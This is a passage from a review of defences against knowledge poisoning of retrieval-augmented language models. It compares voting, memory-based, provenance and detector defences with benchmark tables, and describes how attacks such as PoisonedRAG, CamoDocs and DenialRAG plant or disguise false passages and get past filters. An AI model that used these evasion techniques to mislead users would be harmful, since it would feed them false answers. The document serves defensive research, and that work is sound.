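| Quan and colleagues | None | 71% / 53% / 40% | 73% / 38% / 60% |
| | RobustRAG | 64% / 69% / 11% | 57% / 57% / 30% |
| | RAGSentinel | 69% / 63% / 4% | 68% / 63% / 9% |

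On Natural Questions, the newer defences let through fewer planted answers, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack. On HotpotQA, only 3% of PRA-RAG's responses gave the target answer, but only 37% were correct. The remaining 60% or so may include "I don't know" replies, which the prompt allowed, but the paper doesn't separate these from other wrong answers. The breakdown matters because admitting doubt is far safer than giving a wrong answer.

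None of the three papers measures how confident the defended systems are in the wrong answers they still give. Quan and colleagues warn, however, that when the filter fails, users may get a confidently wrong answer with no visible sign that it failed.

### When the poison is in the majority

The table below compares how many poisoned passages among ten each guarantee can cover.

| Method | Poisoned passages covered | Further condition |
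|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, 6 to 1 with 3 blank | 2 | None |
| RobustRAG | Varies by question | Genuine passages with the answer outnumber poisoned ones |
| PRA-RAG, groups of three | 1 | Clean groups cluster apart from poisoned ones, if the chosen group is to be clean |
| RAGSentinel | 4 | Very wide separation |

When five of the ten passages were poisoned, RobustRAG's certified accuracy fell to zero. RAGSentinel's accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31%, and the attack succeeded more often than it answered correctly.

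The standard PoisonedRAG attack is even worse, because it can fill all five places in the context. Isolation then produces five votes for "Anne Archer" and none for anyone else. The vote counts the attacker's five texts as five sources, so the lead of five passes even the rule that guards against two replaced passages.

A poisoned answer can win a vote with a minority of the passages if it gets more votes than the correct answer. This is probably why Wu and colleagues' attack on a fact-checker was more successful when the fact-checker took a majority vote over separate passages.

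Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results of a good search engine. This is reasonable for popular questions on the open web, but less so for obscure topics or for a shared drive where one person can upload many files.

### Questions that need several passages

Isolation also fails when no single passage contains the whole answer. If one passage names Tami Lynn as the singer and another gives her birthplace, a model that reads them separately can't determine where the singer was born. A planted passage that answers the whole question with a false birthplace then wins the vote because it supplies the only answer.

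HotpotQA consists of questions like this. Quan and colleagues found that RobustRAG lowered accuracy on it by 16 to 21 percentage points for all three models, even without an attack. With RobustRAG in use, attacks with one planted passage still succeeded 23% to 34% of the time, compared with 6% to 18% on Natural Questions. Tan and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy for Mistral-7B in their test but an 11-point loss for Vicuna-7B, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

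Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler ones. RobustRAG can also put several passages in each group. Mistral-7B lost 7 points of accuracy on RealtimeQA with the decoding method, and using groups of three removed that loss. But ten passages then make only four groups, and one planted passage can corrupt its whole group's answer. Defences that choose passages and then let the model read them together avoid part of this problem. With RAGSentinel, Mistral-7B lost only 5 points on HotpotQA, though Llama-3.1-8B lost 15.

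### The cost of many model calls

With ten passages, the keyword method needs eleven model calls instead of one. Each call reads only one passage, so the total time rises less than elevenfold. Xiang and colleagues found that answering this way took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, depending on the method and prompt. Quan and colleagues report that RobustRAG took about 3.2 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 0.5 for ordinary RAG and 1.0 for RAGSentinel, which calls the main model only once.

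The decoding method is poorly suited to some commercial models. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because they would have needed a separate call for every token.

PRA-RAG replaces repeated model calls with comparisons between groups, and the number of groups grows quickly as passages are added. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it took 6 seconds with eight passages, 18 with twelve and 68 with sixteen. Comparing a random sample of 200 groups cut the sixteen-passage time to 11 seconds. Retrieving more passages is the obvious way to keep poisoned ones in the minority, but it will usually make the system slower.

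## Checking passages against memory and against a second search

A vote among the retrieved passages fails once most of them are poisoned. A system then needs outside evidence, either from the model's memory or from another search. Setiawan's comparison with the closed-book answer was the simplest use of memory, but it withheld about half of the right answers. Astute RAG, TrustRAG and ShieldRAG are designed to use outside evidence without losing as many right answers.

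### Astute RAG

In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer about 1,000 questions with and without ten passages from Google Search. For 19.2% of the questions, only one of the two answers was right. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these cases and the answer with retrieval in the other 52.6%, so a system that always chose the same source would get about half of them wrong.

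Astute RAG tries to choose between them in three steps:

1. The model writes down what it remembers as a short passage, or writes nothing if it has no reliable information. Claude wrote 0.69 passages per question on average, with a limit of one.
2. The system labels each passage as memory or external retrieval. The model then groups passages that agree, separates groups that conflict and discards irrelevant material.
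3. The model proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists the criteria as the type of source, confirmation across sources, frequency, thoroughness and the model's own confidence.

One of the paper's examples asks who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's memory and one retrieved passage named Zachary Levi, while four retrieved passages named Jason Lee. The model gave Jason Lee a confidence of 95% because multiple sources confirmed the name, and gave Zachary Levi 25%. Jason Lee was the correct answer, but four planted passages naming Anne Archer could give her a high score for the same reason.

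Astute RAG chose the right answer in about 80% of the conflicts and raised Claude's overall accuracy from 55.5% to 61.7%. Those conflicts came from ordinary search results, with no attacker involved.

### TrustRAG

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) filters the retrieved passages before comparing them with the model's memory. Passages that an attacker generates for the same question tend to have similar embeddings, so TrustRAG sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by embedding and removes a group whose members are unusually alike. A word-overlap check is meant to stop it from discarding genuine passages that share a group with a single poisoned one. The model then writes out relevant information from memory, compares it with the remaining passages and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

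The table shows results for Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2024, with one PoisonedRAG passage per question. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, accuracy under attack, and the attack success rate.

| Set-up | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69% / 42% / 51% | 78% / 28% / 68% | 82% / 52% / 43% |
| Astute RAG | 72% / 69% / 10% | 76% / 60% / 24% | 84% / 77% / 16% |
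| TrustRAG, filter only | 66% / 46% / 40% | 74% / 38% / 54% | 79% / 50% / 44% |
| TrustRAG, complete | 69% / 67% / 11% | 78% / 74% / 13% | 82% / 84% / 12% |

The filter alone did little, as expected, because a single planted passage can't form a suspicious group. Most of the protection came from the model's memory. Without any retrieval, the model answered 70% of the Natural Questions correctly, slightly more than the complete system did under attack. But on HotpotQA the model answered only 57% correctly from memory, so the defended system still gained a good deal from its passages.

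### ShieldRAG and the second search

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, use the retrieved passages mainly to decide what to search for next. (Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *ShieldRAG*, describe an unrelated method that trains the retriever.) The system works as follows:

1. It retrieves five passages and drops any that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question. Heavy overlap can mean that someone wrote the passage to rank highly.
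2. The model answers from each remaining passage alone. Each answer becomes a candidate.
3. The model rewrites the question around each candidate, and the system searches again. It excludes the passages that produced the candidates.
4. The model extracts well-supported claims from the new passages and separately writes down what it remembers. It answers from these two texts without seeing the candidates.

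The next table follows the song question through these steps in two invented cases. In both, the planted passages get past the filter.

| Step | One planted passage, singer remembered | Ten planted passages, singer not remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Anne Archer and Tami Lynn | Only Anne Archer |
| Second search | A discography names Tami Lynn, and biographies of Anne Archer mention no such record | Five more planted passages name Anne Archer |
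| Memory | Tami Lynn | No answer |
| Reason for doubt | The candidates conflict, then new evidence and memory contradict "Anne Archer" | None |

In the first case, disagreement among the candidates raises doubt, and the later steps settle it. In the second, nothing the system sees contradicts the false answer. ShieldRAG is also designed to answer rather than abstain. To make it cautious, a builder would have to add a rule, such as escalating when the new evidence and the model's memory disagree.

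Wei and colleagues tested the system with passages from PoisonedRAG, AuthChain and SentAttack, a method that alters sentences to raise a document's rank. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B with five retrieved passages, followed by the attack success rate where there was an attack.

| Defence | Natural Questions, clean | One planted | Five planted | HotpotQA, clean | One planted | Five planted |
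|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% / 22% | 30% / 64% | 55% | 50% / 33% | 10% / 88% |
| Astute RAG | 80% | 75% / 4% | 64% / 20% | 63% | 56% / 11% | 39% / 44% |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 78% / 3% | 68% / 13% | 57% | 53% / 12% | 45% / 21% |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 84% / 3% | 77% / 5% | 63% | 64% / 9% | 57% / 14% |

ShieldRAG had the highest accuracy in every attacked condition, but with five planted passages it was about as accurate as the same model without retrieval, which got 81% of the Natural Questions and 56% of the HotpotQA questions right. When the collection was clean, ShieldRAG was six or seven percentage points more accurate than the model without retrieval.

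The 14% attack success rate in the table for HotpotQA may also be slightly low. Three further runs with different combinations of poisoned passages gave rates between 17% and 20%.

Both searches use the same collection, so the second can return more poisoned passages. On Natural Questions with five planted passages, at least one of them appeared in the second-round results for 58% of the questions. One likely reason is that the system excludes only passages that produced a candidate, so a passage that the first filter dropped can return in the second search, where the filter compares it with a different question.

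The attack success rate against the full system was 5%. Without the exclusion rule, the rate rose to 19%, and poison reached the second round for 96% of the questions. The rate rose to 14% without the written memory, and to 22% when the system generated a single candidate from all the passages together.

When Wei and colleagues let GPT-4o rewrite the poisoned passages up to ten times per question to get past the word-overlap filter, the attack success rate on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 27%. They did not test attacks that also plant passages for the second round of searches, which might do more damage.

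ShieldRAG averaged nine model calls per question and took almost five times as long as ordinary RAG. TrustRAG needed three calls and took about twice as long, and Astute RAG needed two calls and took 1.6 times as long.

### Questions the model can't answer from memory

A defence that relies on the model's memory works best on questions where the model needs retrieval least. In the ShieldRAG tests, GPT-4o answered 90% of the Natural Questions correctly from memory but only 82% with ordinary retrieval from a clean collection. In the Astute RAG tests, the value of retrieval to Claude varied by subject.

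| Questions | Memory only | Ordinary retrieval | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 82.0% | 76.7% | 84.1% |
| Natural Questions (general) | 47.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.1% |
| PopQA (including obscure facts) | 29.8% | 36.0% | 44.4% |

Ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy on the general questions and raised it on the specialist and obscure ones, where a model is more likely to need help.

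Simple arithmetic shows why this makes the defence difficult. Suppose the model remembers the right answer to a share m of questions and has no answer to the rest. The system keeps every remembered answer and trusts the passages for the other questions. Let g be the share of those other questions that clean passages would answer correctly, and s the attack success rate on them. Then

gain from retrieval = (1 − m) · g

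questions lost to an attack = (1 − m) · s

With g = 0.8 and s = 0.9, a model that remembers 90% of the answers gains 8 percentage points from retrieval and can lose 9% of questions to an attack. A model that remembers only 10% gains 72 points and can lose 81%. The system could refuse to give any answer that the model doesn't remember, but that would remove the whole gain from retrieval. Real models also misremember, so their memory can override a true passage as well as a false one.

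In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, where a model's memory is almost useless. A language model invented the news events and people in NeoQA's questions, so the answers should not be in any model's training data. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on NeoQA and, for comparison, HotpotQA. The last row uses the CamoDocs attack, with ten planted passages per question.

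| Set-up | NeoQA, passages removed | NeoQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, passages removed | HotpotQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | – | 3.3% | – | 37.2% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0% | 29.1% | 0% | 49.1% |
| TrustRAG, no attack | 91.5% | 5.8% | 12.8% | 43.7% |
| TrustRAG, attacked | 55.2% | 9.1% | 25.5% | 33.8% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nearly all the genuine passages and lost most of the benefit of retrieval. Jung and colleagues tried ten similarity thresholds for removing passages. Without an attack, accuracy was below 10% at nine of them and 12.6% at the most permissive, where the filter still removed 64% of the passages.

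The filter probably mistook genuine articles for coordinated ones. NeoQA has 1,440 articles covering only 12 invented storylines, so articles about the same event may look very similar. A company's collection could cause the same problem if it holds many versions of one policy. These accuracy figures don't show whether the system declined the other questions or answered them wrongly, and only a wrong answer would mislead a user.

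The CamoDocs attack exploits the opposite weakness by mixing the false claim with ordinary text and altering some of the words so that the planted passages don't resemble each other. On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed fewer passages under this attack than it did with no attack. CamoDocs succeeded against TrustRAG on 23% of the NeoQA questions and 29% of the HotpotQA questions, while PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 8% of the HotpotQA questions.

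### Disputing what the model remembers

Even when the model has memorized the right answer, an attacker can give it a reason to reject that answer. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) does this with a single passage of at most 100 words. The passage names the right answer, presents it as a common misconception and explains how the mistake supposedly arose. In one example, the question is how many episodes the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has, and the right answer is 23. The planted passage says that there are 24, and that older summaries counted a two-part finale as one episode.

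CorruptRAG passages also mention the right answer but say it has become outdated, while DenialRAG passages say it was always wrong. For the song question, a DenialRAG passage might claim that early catalogues credited Tami Lynn by mistake. When a defence then prompts the model to answer from memory, "Tami Lynn" looks like the mistake the passage described.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the attack against five defences: TrustRAG, Astute RAG, RobustRAG, InstructRAG (which prompts the model to assess the passages sceptically) and paraphrasing the user's question before searching. The table gives the attack success rates on Natural Questions with one planted passage in the collection.

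| Model | No defence | Paraphrasing | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | Astute RAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 78% | 86% | 53% | 77% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 72% | 81% | 50% | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 76% | 46% | 48% | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 64% | 18% | 41% | 68% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 55% | 19% | 36% | 8% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 52% | 28% | 26% | 62% | 8% |

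Astute RAG nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.2 but gave DeepSeek V4 Flash no protection. Perhaps the models differ in how readily they accept the passage's account of their supposed mistake, but the experiment doesn't test this.

RobustRAG did best for every model except GPT-5.2, probably because the denial can't discredit passages that the model reads separately. A single planted passage is also the easiest to outvote. On HotpotQA, where isolation works less well, the attack still succeeded between 10% and 42% of the time under RobustRAG.

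Removing the denial and leaving only the false claim lowered the average success rate from 79.0% to 58.5% across four models on Natural Questions, with no defence in place. But GPT-5.5, the newest GPT model tested, gave the target answer for 44% of these questions under DenialRAG and 46% under PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG reached 76%, so claiming that the answer had changed worked better against that model than claiming that it had always been wrong.

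These results also make TrustRAG look much weaker than the ShieldRAG tests do. With Llama-3.1-8B and Natural Questions, AuthChain succeeded against TrustRAG 51% of the time in Zhurekbay and colleagues' test but only 3% in Wei and colleagues'. Part of the difference may come from scoring. Zhurekbay and colleagues count any response that contains the target answer, even if it goes on to reject it, whereas Wei and colleagues use a judge model to check whether the response supports the target answer. The tests also used different questions and planted passages, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

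### Checking who published a passage

Defences can also check where a passage came from. Quan and colleagues point out that a defence that examines only the surface of the text relies on material the attacker controls. In ToxicRAG, for example, a single planted document claims that several authorities agree. A system that counts the names in the text would find several sources, but recording who published the document would show that there is only one.

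Such records are easiest to keep in a closed collection. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that systems with a fixed collection typically know their sources in advance and limit who can add to them. A company can therefore record which account uploaded each file, and an attacker can't change that record by writing a more persuasive passage. On the open web, a domain name shows where a page was published but not who controls the site.

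There is little direct evidence on how well such checks work against poisoning. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) recommends verifying provenance but does not test it. It makes the recommendation because paraphrasing, filtering out unusual text and checking retrieval consistency remain ineffective. Lu and colleagues, who introduced ToxicRAG, mention methods for tracing a wrong answer back to the responsible passages but leave testing them to future work. Tracing could help an operator clean the collection, but only after someone notices an error.

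Astute RAG's source labels distinguish only memory from retrieval, so they don't help the model tell one publisher from another. Removing the labels lowered overall accuracy from 59.2% to 58.6%. In the more relevant experiments on copied news reports, a note about the shared source helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the smaller models. A builder would therefore do better to enforce a rule about shared sources in software than to rely on the model to discount them.

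One such rule would give each publisher a single vote. Suppose the retriever returns five passages naming Anne Archer and two, from different publishers, naming Tami Lynn. Counting passages puts Anne Archer ahead 5 to 2. If an attacker uploaded all five of the Anne Archer passages from one account, counting publishers puts Tami Lynn ahead 2 to 1. But if the attacker used five accounts, Anne Archer leads 5 to 2 under either rule. Computer scientists call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

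Under a stricter rule, the system would answer only when at least n independent publishers agree. An attacker would then need n identities, which may be hard to get inside a company but are easy to get on the web. The rule would also block any true answer that appears in only one place, such as a holiday allowance stated only in a company's staff handbook.

For questions like that, trusting a named authority makes more sense than counting publishers. For example, the operator could accept holiday rules only from the personnel department's files. This protects the answer as long as the attacker can't edit those files. It works less well for trusted sites that strangers can edit, such as Wikipedia. Limiting a web assistant to a short list of trusted publishers would also exclude many of the small sites that hold obscure facts.

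## Detecting poisoned passages and choosing a threshold

A system that can't establish who published a passage can still look for signs of poisoning, either in the text or in the model's internal workings as it processes the passage. A detector scores each passage for these signs, and the system removes or double-checks any that score above a threshold. Several published detectors do very well in tests. Whether they would do as well in real use depends on how the testers wrote the poisoned passages and where the operator sets the threshold.

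### Signs in the text

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₍<t₎))

where wₜ is token t of T, and w₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Garbled text scores high, so a filter can remove passages above some limit.

Filtering out passages with high perplexity catches some attacks that insert odd strings of tokens to influence the retriever, but not fluent ones. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, report a perplexity of 143 for ordinary documents from Natural Questions. Adding a copy of the question lowered it to 119, and having a trained model rewrite the document lowered it to 74, so a perplexity filter would remove the ordinary documents first. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, ran a perplexity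 filter on PoisonedRAG's published passages for Natural Questions, and it missed all of them.

FilterRAG, from Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looks for passages crammed with words from the question and its answer. A small model first answers the question from each passage alone. The filter then calculates

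density = occurrences of words related to the question or that answer / distinct words in the passage

and removes the passage if the density reaches a threshold ε. To take invented numbers, a short planted passage with 10 related words and 25 distinct ones scores 0.4, while a longer biography with 7 related words and 70 distinct ones scores 0.1. The table shows what different thresholds did on MS-MARCO with GPT-4, which answered 85% of the questions correctly when there was no attack.

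| Threshold ε | Poisoned share of the passages kept | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 20% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28% |

A threshold of 0.2 is clearly best here, but the researchers could identify it only because they knew which passages they had planted. They also gave the filter two poisoned and two clean passages for every question. An operator has no labelled poisoned passages for tuning the threshold, and a collection of short, direct answers would need a higher threshold than a collection of long articles. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the single threshold with a classifier that also uses perplexity and other features, but it needs labelled poisoned passages for training.

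Pathmanathan and colleagues' two methods, RAGMask and RAGPart, target documents that rank highly only because an attacker added something to them. RAGMask hides a few words at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If the similarity drops sharply, the high score came mostly from those words, so the system deletes them and ranks the document again. RAGPart cuts every document into fragments, averages the fragments' vectors in different combinations, runs the search once for each combination, and keeps the documents that come up most often. Five fragments taken three at a time give ten combinations. If the attacker's words are in two of the fragments, only three combinations contain both, and the averaging should dilute the effect in the other seven.

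Neither method can stop a false passage that is naturally relevant to the query. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin, and the Anne Archer passage is another. Hiding the song's title would lower the Anne Archer passage's similarity to the query, but it would also lower the similarity of the genuine passage about Tami Lynn.

Trained text classifiers also perform poorly on subtle edits. *RAGuard* (2026) tested one built on BERT, a small language model, on pairs of genuine documents and poisoned rewrites. On Natural Questions, its AUROC was about 0.69, and at the chosen threshold it caught only 23% of the poisoned rewrites.

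### Signs inside the model

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, detect poisoned responses from the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes, at the last token of the prompt. They trained a network to distinguish activations recorded when clean passages led to the right answer from those recorded when poisoned passages led to the target answer. On five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the network caught about 98% of poisoned responses and wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones.

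Those two groups are the easiest to separate. A deployed system also produces wrong answers from clean passages and right answers despite poisoned ones, and the comparison includes neither. When Ren and colleagues ran RevPRAG on a mixture that included failed attacks, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.75. RevPRAG also needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial models don't expose.

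Another internal signal is attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes a new one. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) argue that a few poisoned passages can override a larger number of genuine ones only by influencing the answer more, and that this extra influence should appear as extra attention. Their filter removes passages that receive unusually high attention. If the main model is closed, the filter can use attention weights from an open model instead. They treat attention as a rough proxy for influence and don't claim that it shows what caused the answer.

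Like the voting defences, this filter assumes that most retrieved passages are genuine. It also needs at least two genuine passages that support the answer. If only one genuine passage names Tami Lynn, it may draw the most attention and the filter may remove it. Attackers can also adapt, and up to 35% of attacks succeeded when Choudhary and colleagues designed them to draw less attention.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which looks for the opposite pattern, in which several passages push the model towards the same words. In a balanced setting, TRACE caught about 88% of poisoned contexts and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. A stricter setting cut the false alarms to 7.7%. Clean passages can also agree with each other, and on 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the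 right answer, the balanced setting raised a false alarm 39% of the time.

### Attention per passage in D-SCAN

Ren and colleagues, who measured "blind confidence" under poisoning, call their attention-based detector D-SCAN. For passage Dₖ, with Lₖ tokens, they calculate

Attn(Dₖ) = (1/Lₖ) · Σₜ Σⱼ αₜⱼ

where αₜⱼ is the attention from answer token t to token j of the passage. Dividing by Lₖ stops a long passage from scoring high merely because it has more tokens. They scale the scores to add up to 1, which gives each passage a share wₖ, and take the entropy of the shares:

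H = −Σₖ wₖ · log wₖ

The table works this out for three invented cases with five passages, using natural logarithms.

| Attention shares | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.20 for each passage | 1.61 |
| 0.40 for two passages, 0.067 for each of the others | 1.27 |
| 0.80 for one passage, 0.05 for each of the others | 0.78 |

The entropy was lower when the context included PoisonedRAG passages than when all the passages were clean, and the poisoned passages received the larger shares of attention. The researchers call this "attention collapse". Entropy alone can't show that a passage is false. The last row could come from a context with one planted passage, or from a clean one in which one passage names Tami Lynn and the other four are about soul music in general. The test questions needed facts from several articles, which probably spread the attention out in the clean cases, so the contrast may be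 weaker for questions that one passage can answer.

D-SCAN calculates the entropy and similar statistics for each passage and each token, then passes them to a linear classifier. In half of the test cases, planted passages replaced two of the five retrieved ones. The table gives AUROC on three sets of questions.

| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten sampled answers | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
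| D-SCAN, one answer | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| D-SCAN, no per-passage statistics | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| D-SCAN, no per-token statistics | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to detect poison | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

D-SCAN did best on all three, though prompting a small model came fairly close. Llama-3.1-8B, prompted the same way, barely beat guessing. The per-passage statistics mattered more on 2Wiki, and the per-token statistics mattered more on HotpotQA. D-SCAN also caught attacks that had failed to change the answer, which would give an operator an early warning.

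### Test sets that give the poison away

Kumar and Sahaym argue that results like these depend heavily on how researchers construct the poisoned passages. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. A detector that only checks for the question therefore separates poisoned passages from clean ones perfectly.

An attacker doesn't have to include the question. Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from the attack's own passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them from a collection of about 24,000 documents, though fewer would get through in a collection of millions. Kumar and Sahaym then ran the same detectors on the passages with and without the question. One detector was RAGuard, a filter by Cheng and colleagues that is unrelated to the system of the same name described above. It compares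 the perplexity of a passage's two halves and checks the passage's similarity to the question.

| Detector | AUROC, with question | AUROC, without | Poison missed, with question | Poison missed, without | Clean passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.953 | 0.758 | 19% | 76% | 6% |
| Check for the question only | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0% | 88% | 2% |
| Perplexity | 0.773 | 0.729 | 100% | 100% | under 1% |
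| TrustRAG's filter | – | – | 0% | 7% | 15% |

The performance of TrustRAG's filter barely dropped because PoisonedRAG's five passages per question still resemble each other. This resemblance is a feature of PoisonedRAG in particular, and CamoDocs avoids it.

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used poison containing the target question, and another five used poison that stood out in a different way, such as unusual length or repeated text. In D-SCAN's evaluation, one of those five, the clean passages are all 100 words long and the poisoned ones are 119 to 162, so word count alone separates them with an AUROC of 0.999.

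This weakens the evidence for D-SCAN as a detector more than it weakens the finding about attention. If all five passages received the same total attention and two were 40% longer, dividing by length would give the longer ones smaller shares and lower the entropy only from 1.61 to 1.60. Length alone therefore doesn't explain why the poisoned passages had larger shares. But the classifier also uses per-token statistics, which can change with the number of tokens, so some of its AUROC may come from length. It can't be relying on length alone, because counting words would have worked better than D-SCAN did.

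Kumar and Sahaym didn't rerun D-SCAN, so the size of the effect is unknown. A fair test would use passages of equal length and include true passages that state their answer as plainly as the poisoned ones do, because a plainly stated answer could attract attention as well as raise confidence. Until someone runs that test, D-SCAN's figures show only that it can recognise PoisonedRAG passages among Wikipedia extracts, not that it can recognise false evidence in general.

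### Ranking and deciding

Another weakness of AUROC is that it measures whether poisoned passages score higher than clean ones, while a running system has to compare each score with a fixed threshold. The operating point is that threshold and the misses and false alarms it produces.

Suppose clean passages score between 0.01 and 0.10, poisoned ones score 0.99, and the threshold is 0.5. The detector catches every poisoned passage. An attacker then rewrites the poisoned passages so that they score 0.20. They still score higher than every clean passage, so AUROC stays at 1, but the detector misses them all because they fall below the threshold.

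Kumar and Sahaym found a similar problem with their own detector. On medical abstracts, it caught every PoisonedRAG-style passage, partly because the planted passages were much shorter than the genuine ones. When they padded the poisoned passages to normal length with shuffled words, AUROC remained high at 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6% of them at its deployed threshold.

A lower threshold, set so that 5% of clean passages raised an alarm, would have cut the misses to 32.1%, but an operator who didn't know about the padding would have had no reason to lower it. Setting the threshold from the scores of clean passages requires no labelled poison, but it helped less. When the test used real sentences as padding, this method reduced the misses from 98% to 75% and raised false alarms by 1.5 percentage points. When the researchers removed both the question and the difference in length, AUROC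 fell to 0.503, which is so close to random ranking that changing the threshold would not help.

A different kind of classifier with the same inputs still caught all the padded poison, so the padded result doesn't apply to every detector, although this classifier also failed once both clues were gone. Each test used only 40 questions. Still, the padded result shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and give almost no protection, and 12 of the 21 evaluations report no false-alarm rate at the threshold they use.

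### Passing, escalating or blocking a passage

A system can use a detector's score to choose among three actions. Kumar and Sahaym describe a gate between the retriever and the model that can pass a passage, block it or escalate it to a further check. Let p be the probability that the passage is poisoned. Passing it has an expected loss of p times the loss from missing a poisoned passage, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from blocking a good one. Escalating has a fixed loss, whether or not the passage is poisoned.

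With only two options, the gate should block when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a wrongly blocked passage. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The next table adds escalation at a cost of 0.3, with a wrongly blocked passage costing 1 and a miss costing 10. All these costs are invented.

| Probability of poison | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of escalating | Cheapest choice |
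|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.30 | Pass |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Escalate |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Block |

With these costs, the gate passes anything below 0.03, blocks anything above 0.70 and escalates the rest. The gate doesn't use the model's confidence, so it could send the edited song passage for checking even though the model would give "Anne Archer" a confidence of 0.95.

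There is little evidence yet on how well such a gate works. The main experiments in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* use only passing and blocking. In 12 of 26 test conditions, nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so three rules for setting the threshold led to the same decision on every passage, and those conditions can't show which threshold is best.

### When poison is rare

The gate's p should also reflect how common poison is in the system where the gate runs. Test sets contain far more poison than a real collection would. Half of D-SCAN's test cases were poisoned, and so were half of the passages given to FilterRAG. By contrast, Jung and colleagues planted 1,000 passages in a HotpotQA collection of 5.2 million, about 0.02%, which was enough to attack 100 questions.

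The table shows this effect for a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of poisoned passages and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Each row covers 100,000 passages.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned passages caught | Clean passages flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 0.02% | 18 | 4,999 | 0.4% |

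The AUROC would be the same in every row, but when one passage in a thousand is poisoned, more than 98% of the detector's alarms are false.

Published detectors have the same difficulty. RevPRAG detects 98% of poisoned responses and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, so if one response in a thousand were poisoned, about 9% of its alarms would be real. In a test with equal numbers of poisoned and genuine documents, 85% of the passages flagged by the BERT classifier in *RAGuard* were poisoned, which implies that it flagged about 4% of the genuine ones. If one document in a thousand were poisoned, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

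Individual scores need the same correction. If a detector trained on half-poisoned data gives a passage a 0.95 chance of being poisoned, the odds are 19 to 1. Where only one passage in a thousand is poisoned, the odds fall to 19 to 999, or a probability of about 0.02. With the penalties above, the gate should let that passage through.

Choosing the right rate is hard because an attack targets particular questions. Most of the passages retrieved for a targeted question may be planted, while almost all other questions get none. So the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned depends on how often users ask the targeted questions, which the operator doesn't know.

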